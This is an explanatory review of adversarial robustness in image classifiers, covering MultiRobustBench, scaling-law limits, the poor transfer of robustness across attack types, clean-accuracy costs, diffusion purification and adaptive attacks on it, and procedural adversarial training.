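The benchmark result has three possible explanations. Adversarial training may protect a network only against the kinds of change used in training. A single network may be unable to resist many kinds of attack without losing accuracy against each. Or the test may be too strict for any method, since adding attacks can only lower a worst-case score, and the strongest attacks may change what a picture shows. At the usual attack strengths, the first explanation accounts for most of the below-chance scores, and training on several attacks at once usually lowers accuracy by only a few points. Published results don't settle which explanation holds at the benchmark's highest strengths.

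### How to tell the explanations apart

To distinguish between these possibilities, researchers could train one network on all nine of MultiRobustBench's attack types at their top strengths, then compare it with networks each trained on a single type and with people who label the same attacked pictures.

| Specialists | Network trained on all nine types | People | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
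| Well above chance | Close to the specialists | Mostly right | Training does not transfer to new attacks |
| Well above chance | Far below the specialists | Mostly right | One network struggles to combine several kinds of robustness |
| Near chance | Near chance | Mostly wrong | The attacks are too strong |
| Near chance | Near chance | Mostly right | Current training is too weak even for one attack at a time |

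Parts of this experiment have already been done. StAdv pushes the accuracy of noise-trained CIFAR-10 networks below chance, but a network trained on StAdv still classifies more than half of the attacked pictures correctly, so those pictures must contain enough information to identify them. Networks trained on StAdv, ReColor and two types of noise together also stay well above chance on the union of all four. The noise-trained networks therefore fail because their robustness does not transfer to StAdv.

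Attacks that change only a few pixels show a similar pattern. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports tests in which the attacker could change 20 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture. A model trained on ℓ∞ noise and another trained on ℓ2 noise fell below 10% accuracy, while a smaller network trained on pixel-sparse attacks kept about 32%.

Lack of transfer explains the results for elastic attacks less well. It would lead us to expect a much larger gain from adding these attacks to other training than the one observed. Either the kinds of robustness compete, or the methods used to combine them were poor.

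Testing against many attacks makes a low score more likely, but a high score is still possible unless the attacks destroy or change what the pictures show. The number of attacks alone therefore can't explain the result.

### Does scale help?

Larger networks and more training data do improve robustness to the noise used in training, but slowly. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how slowly for ℓ∞ noise at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures, using several image generators of different quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss, which for synthetic pictures of perfect quality is

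$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, while E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. When the loss is converted into accuracy, the formula predicts a maximum of about 90%.

Bartoldson and colleagues used these formulas to choose the size of the network and dataset, and trained a model with 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean pictures. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors of the kind current in 2024. To get this estimate, they assumed the same training method and extrapolated far beyond any network they trained. A more efficient method could change the estimate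 a great deal.

The 73.71% model still led RobustBench in April 2026. The 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04% on the same leaderboard, so seven years of work added about 30 points and the next two years added none. MeanSparse, a method that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features, appeared to improve on the 73.71% model until it was tested with a stronger attack. It raised the model's AutoAttack score to 75.28%, but the stronger attack reduced that to 73.10%, slightly below the original model's score. On another network, MeanSparse raised the score from 71.07% to 72.08%, and the stronger attack reduced it to 68.94%.

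To find out why the predicted ceiling was below 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 attacked test pictures that fooled their best model. Three members of the team labelled all of them and were right about 64% of the time on average. If people also got the other 7,371 pictures right, their accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can read images, would score 85.31% on the same assumption.

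They judged 727 of the pictures invalid, meaning that the attack had left no recognisable example of the labelled class. A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four labellers (the three people and GPT-4) named its class correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. The model and most of the people gave the same wrong class for 39% of the invalid pictures. Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the model's accuracy to 79.49% and people's estimated accuracy to 96.46%.

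The match between the two ceilings may be partly a coincidence. The human estimate comes from three researchers looking at pictures designed to fool one network. Attacks designed to fool people would lower the estimate, while attacks on a less robust network would probably raise it by leaving more pictures recognisable.

Still, the study somewhat supports the view that standard tests are too strict. Even at the usual strength, ℓ∞ noise spoiled about 7% of the test set, and MultiRobustBench allows noise three times as strong. But 7% is far below the two thirds that an attack would have to spoil to explain the benchmark's scores. No comparable human study is available for the spatial attacks that generally caused the lowest scores.

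### Does resisting noise help against other attacks?

Higher accuracy against noise is a poor predictor of robustness to spatial attacks. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 706 models, most trained on one type of noise. They fitted straight lines relating the models' accuracy under their training attack to their accuracy under other attacks.

For other types or strengths of noise, the line explained more than 70% of the variation between models. The relation was also fairly strong for ReColor. But for ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 models, accuracy under ℓ∞ noise explained almost none of the variation in accuracy under StAdv or LPA, Laidlaw and colleagues' strong LPIPS-limited attack.

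Li and colleagues then extended the lines to a hypothetical model with 100% accuracy under the attack it was trained on. Its predicted average accuracy over six other attacks was 52% for ℓ∞ training on CIFAR-10, 35% for ℓ2 training on CIFAR-10, and 52% for ℓ∞ training on ImageNet. Accuracy under the worst of the six could be much lower. These estimates apply to current methods, and a method that departs from the trend can exceed them.

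The table shows five of the CIFAR-10 models. The six attacks are ℓ∞ noise at 12/255, ℓ2 noise at 0.5, StAdv, ReColor, and two LPIPS-limited attacks.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ noise at 8/255 | Average of six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ noise, 50 million synthetic pictures | 93.2% | 70.7% | 35.8% |
| Mixture of a robust and an ordinary network | 95.2% | 69.5% | 46.7% |
| ℓ∞ noise, with hypersphere embedding | 85.1% | 53.8% | 46.2% |
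| ℓ∞ noise, small network | 83.4% | 49.4% | 27.9% |
| LPIPS-limited changes, with variation regularisation | 72.5% | 29.4% | 47.8% |

The first model scores 21 points higher than the small network in the fourth row against the noise it trained on, but only eight points higher on the other attacks. Hypersphere embedding, which gives a network's internal features a fixed length, and the mixture both do far better on the other attacks than expected from their scores against noise. Both are promising, but the tests rely on attacks that follow gradients, so some of their advantage could come from gradient masking.

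The LPIPS-trained model has the best average accuracy across the six attacks but the worst accuracy under ordinary ℓ∞ noise. This looks like a trade-off between kinds of robustness, though the average favours this model because two of the attacks use the kind of change it trained on.

Larger models don't close the gap between robustness to the training attack and robustness to new ones. Li and colleagues found that increasing model size helped much more against the training attack, in line with the MultiRobustBench experiments on network size. Many later papers have continued to raise scores against noise. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), for example, improves adversarial training by having the classifier also learn from the internal features of an image generator. It also finds that more synthetic data still helps. Its main results are for AutoAttack,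 so they don't show whether spatial robustness improves too.

### What robustness costs on ordinary pictures

Adversarially trained models make more mistakes on unaltered pictures than ordinary models do, but papers rarely report how many more. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calculated the difference for 186 models from RobustBench. The fairest comparison is with an ordinarily trained network of the same design, which was available for 90 of them. The last column instead compares the ten most robust models with the best ordinary classifier of any design.

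| Pictures and training noise | Mean clean accuracy | Mean loss, same design | Mean loss of top ten, any design |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ at 8/255 | 87.5% | 7.9 points | 5.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 at 0.5 | 91.8% | 4.0 points | 5.7 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ at 8/255 | 66.6% | 14.0 points | 21.2 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ at 4/255 | 73.1% | 8.5 points | 13.1 points |

The same-design figures are averages over different training methods. They may understate how much adversarial training hurts performance, because many robust models train on millions of extra pictures, which would probably help an ordinary network too.

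The ten CIFAR-10 models most robust to ℓ∞ noise average 93.65% clean accuracy, compared with 87.49% for all 98 models in that group. Better data and larger networks improve both clean and robust accuracy, so a more robust model can be at least as accurate as an older, less robust one. But robust models are still less accurate than the best ordinary models.

Whether adversarial training is worth the lost accuracy on clean images depends on how often attacks occur and which kind they are. The CIFAR-10 models trained on ℓ∞ noise average 53.4% accuracy under that noise, where an ordinary network scores about zero, but they lose 7.9 points on clean images. If all mistakes are equally bad, these models make fewer mistakes overall than an ordinary network once more than about 13% of inputs carry this attack. If an attack pushes both networks close to zero, the defended network makes more mistakes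 overall because it is less accurate on clean images.

### Cleaning the picture before classifying it

Diffusion purification, which adds noise to a picture and has an image generator clean it up, seemed to avoid the transfer problem. The defender doesn't have to choose an attack type in advance and can put the purifier in front of an existing classifier. *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025) argues for this approach, citing adversarial training's limited protection against new attacks and the better scores reported for purifiers against noise.

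Later tests greatly reduced those scores. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) identified two main problems with the earlier tests. Many used inaccurate gradients, and most purified the final attacked picture only once, although a different random draw could give a different answer. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) had also warned that a single trial misses the risk from attackers who resubmit the same picture.

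Kassis and colleagues corrected the gradients and purified each picture ten times. They scored the results in two ways, either counting a picture as broken if any of the ten copies gave a wrong answer, or taking a majority vote. These are their results for two purifiers on 256 CIFAR-10 pictures:

| Purifier | Clean, by vote | ℓ∞ noise, all ten copies right | ℓ∞ noise, majority vote | Low-frequency attack, majority vote |
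|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 91.02% | 17.19% | 39.45% | 3.13% |
| GDMP | 92.19% | 7.03% | 16.8% | 0.39% |

Against ℓ∞ noise, a majority vote keeps both purifiers above chance. The low-frequency attack pushes both far below chance, even with a vote over 128 copies. DiffPure got about eight of the 256 pictures right, while guessing would get about 26 on average. This result extends the pattern to randomised defences, which MultiRobustBench excluded.

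The low-frequency attack changes neighbouring pixels together, under an LPIPS limit of 0.05. Ordinary noise attacks make each pixel differ from its neighbours, and the purifier's own noise easily masks those differences, but it doesn't mask smooth changes. The same attack also reduced an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network to 0.78% accuracy, so neither purification nor adversarial training had an advantage here.

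Kassis and colleagues also give a theoretical explanation for why purification fails. The generator is a neural network, like the classifier, so its output depends on the picture it receives. An attacker with accurate gradients can follow them back through every cleaning step and steer the generator towards a picture that the classifier gets wrong. Purification's designers had assumed that the generator would pull any attacked picture back towards natural ones.

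Other studies support this conclusion. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) attributes most of a purifier's resistance to its randomness, which hides the most damaging direction from the attacker, and finds that the purifier has little ability to remove the attack itself. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that purifiers rarely restore the original picture and mostly smooth the changes. It also explains the high scores from an older shortcut, which computes gradients as if the purifier left the picture unchanged. That is nearly true of a simple blur but not of a diffusion model. With this shortcut, Kassis and colleagues measured 72.27% for DiffPure by majority vote, compared with 39.45% using exact gradients.

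Purification may still improve. *TARO* reports that a newer purifier held up far better than DiffPure-type defences against low-frequency attacks, including pictures attacked to fool another purifier, but its designers ran those tests themselves. Another purifier, MimicDiffusion, had a reported accuracy of 92.67% against adaptive attacks before Kassis and colleagues reduced it to 25.78% under majority vote, and to 2.73% when a single wrong copy counted as a failure.

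### Updating the model after an attack

Dai and colleagues argue in their position paper that a fixed model is the wrong goal. They expect attackers to keep finding new types of change, so they think a defence should also specify how to recover from them. They call this *adversarial resilience*. Its requirements are similar to those of continual adaptive robustness, which allows a grace period for updating the model after each new attack, but adversarial resilience also limits the error on unaltered inputs.

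Resilience is harder to achieve because the defender doesn't learn exactly how the new attack works and sees only the altered inputs that arrive after deployment. To learn from them, the defender would have to notice the attack, pick out the altered inputs and find their correct labels.

This approach fits how security teams already work, since they expect to patch systems after release. It is most useful where a few early failures do limited harm and the attacker will keep using the same method. It does little for a system where one wrong answer can cause serious harm.

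Resilience also doesn't remove the need to resist attacks the defender hasn't seen. Random guessing gives 90% error on CIFAR-10, so any error limit below 90% on a new attack requires the model to beat guessing before the update arrives. The benchmarked models failed to do this on their worst attacks. A defender could set a looser limit, but the model would then offer almost no protection until the update.

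### Searching for hard scenes

Another response is to change what the attacker controls. Nugent and Deng (2026), in *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, train networks on pictures from a scene generator, a program that turns a short list of numbers into a rendered picture and its correct answer. The numbers control such things as lighting, the position of furniture or a person's pose. If u is the list of numbers, the aim is to reduce the largest error anywhere in the generator's range:

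$$W(\theta) = \max_{u \in [0,1]^d} \ell(\theta, u)$$

The training method, Simple-PAT, runs 16 searches at once. Each search draws 14 scenes from a bell-shaped distribution over the settings, measures the network's error on them, and moves the distribution towards the scenes with the highest error. The network trains on these 224 scenes and 32 random ones, then the searches continue against the updated network. The program occasionally restarts searches that find only easy scenes or get too close to each other.

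Nugent and Deng tested this on four tasks: estimating the slope of a surface, marking the pixels that belong to a chair in simple and in crowded rooms, and locating a person's joints. For each task, they searched for failures with up to 150 million queries in total. Simple-PAT reduced the worst error found by an average factor of 2.11 compared with training on random scenes, and by a factor of 1.75 compared with the best alternative that gives extra weight to difficult scenes.

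On the joint-location task, the worst error fell from 742 to 389 millimetres, while the median error rose from 16 to 27. A defender who cares mainly about rare, large failures might accept the higher median error.

This approach avoids one problem with increasingly strong noise, which can hide the correct answer. The generator computes the answer from the scene itself, and its designers restrict the scenes so that the answer stays visible. A large error is therefore much less likely to come from an unfair test.

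But the training and the test search the same range of scenes. The results show that training on hard cases reduces their number, but they don't show that the benefit transfers to other kinds of change. In a repeat of the surface task with 15 training runs, the median worst-case error was 24.5 degrees, and two networks still had errors above 40. The range is also so large that the search can miss failures. All the training scenes were synthetic, and Nugent and Deng leave transfer to real photographs for later work.

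### When the worst case matters

Worst-case accuracy is the right measure when an attacker can study the model and then choose the attack. A spammer who can submit unlimited messages needs only one method that works, so average accuracy against methods nobody uses is irrelevant. The number of attempts also matters, because a randomised defence makes occasional mistakes. These are less of a risk for a login system that blocks people after ten attempts than for a spam filter that allows unlimited retries.

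Nobody selects ordinary variation, such as weather or a different camera, to do the most damage, so the expected accuracy is an average over conditions, weighted by how often each occurs. A benchmark that weights every condition equally only approximates this, and users should adjust the weights to their setting. Li and colleagues also tested models on naturally different or degraded pictures while applying the attack used in training. Even a CIFAR-10 model with perfect robustness to ℓ∞ noise on the usual test set would be expected to average only 66% on these pictures, and such an ImageNet model 43%.

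Averages can also mislead if they cover too narrow a range of conditions. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) shows that one model can beat another at a given level of blur or other degradation, but do much worse when that level rises slightly. Even without an attacker, the worst case matters when a single failure could injure someone, as with a self-driving car.

The comparison with guessing tests robustness, but it should not decide which classifier to deploy. The model with the best average ratio on MultiRobustBench has 88.87% clean accuracy. Even if its worst attack reduced its accuracy to zero on attacked inputs, it would make fewer mistakes than a constant classifier unless at least about 89% of its inputs were attacked. If most of a system's inputs are harmless, worst-case accuracy below chance is a reason to add other safeguards rather than to replace the model with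 guessing.

Many deterministic defences for language models also have near-zero robustness in worst-case tests. However, refusing harmful requests has no natural chance level, since a model that refused everything would resist every attack but be useless.
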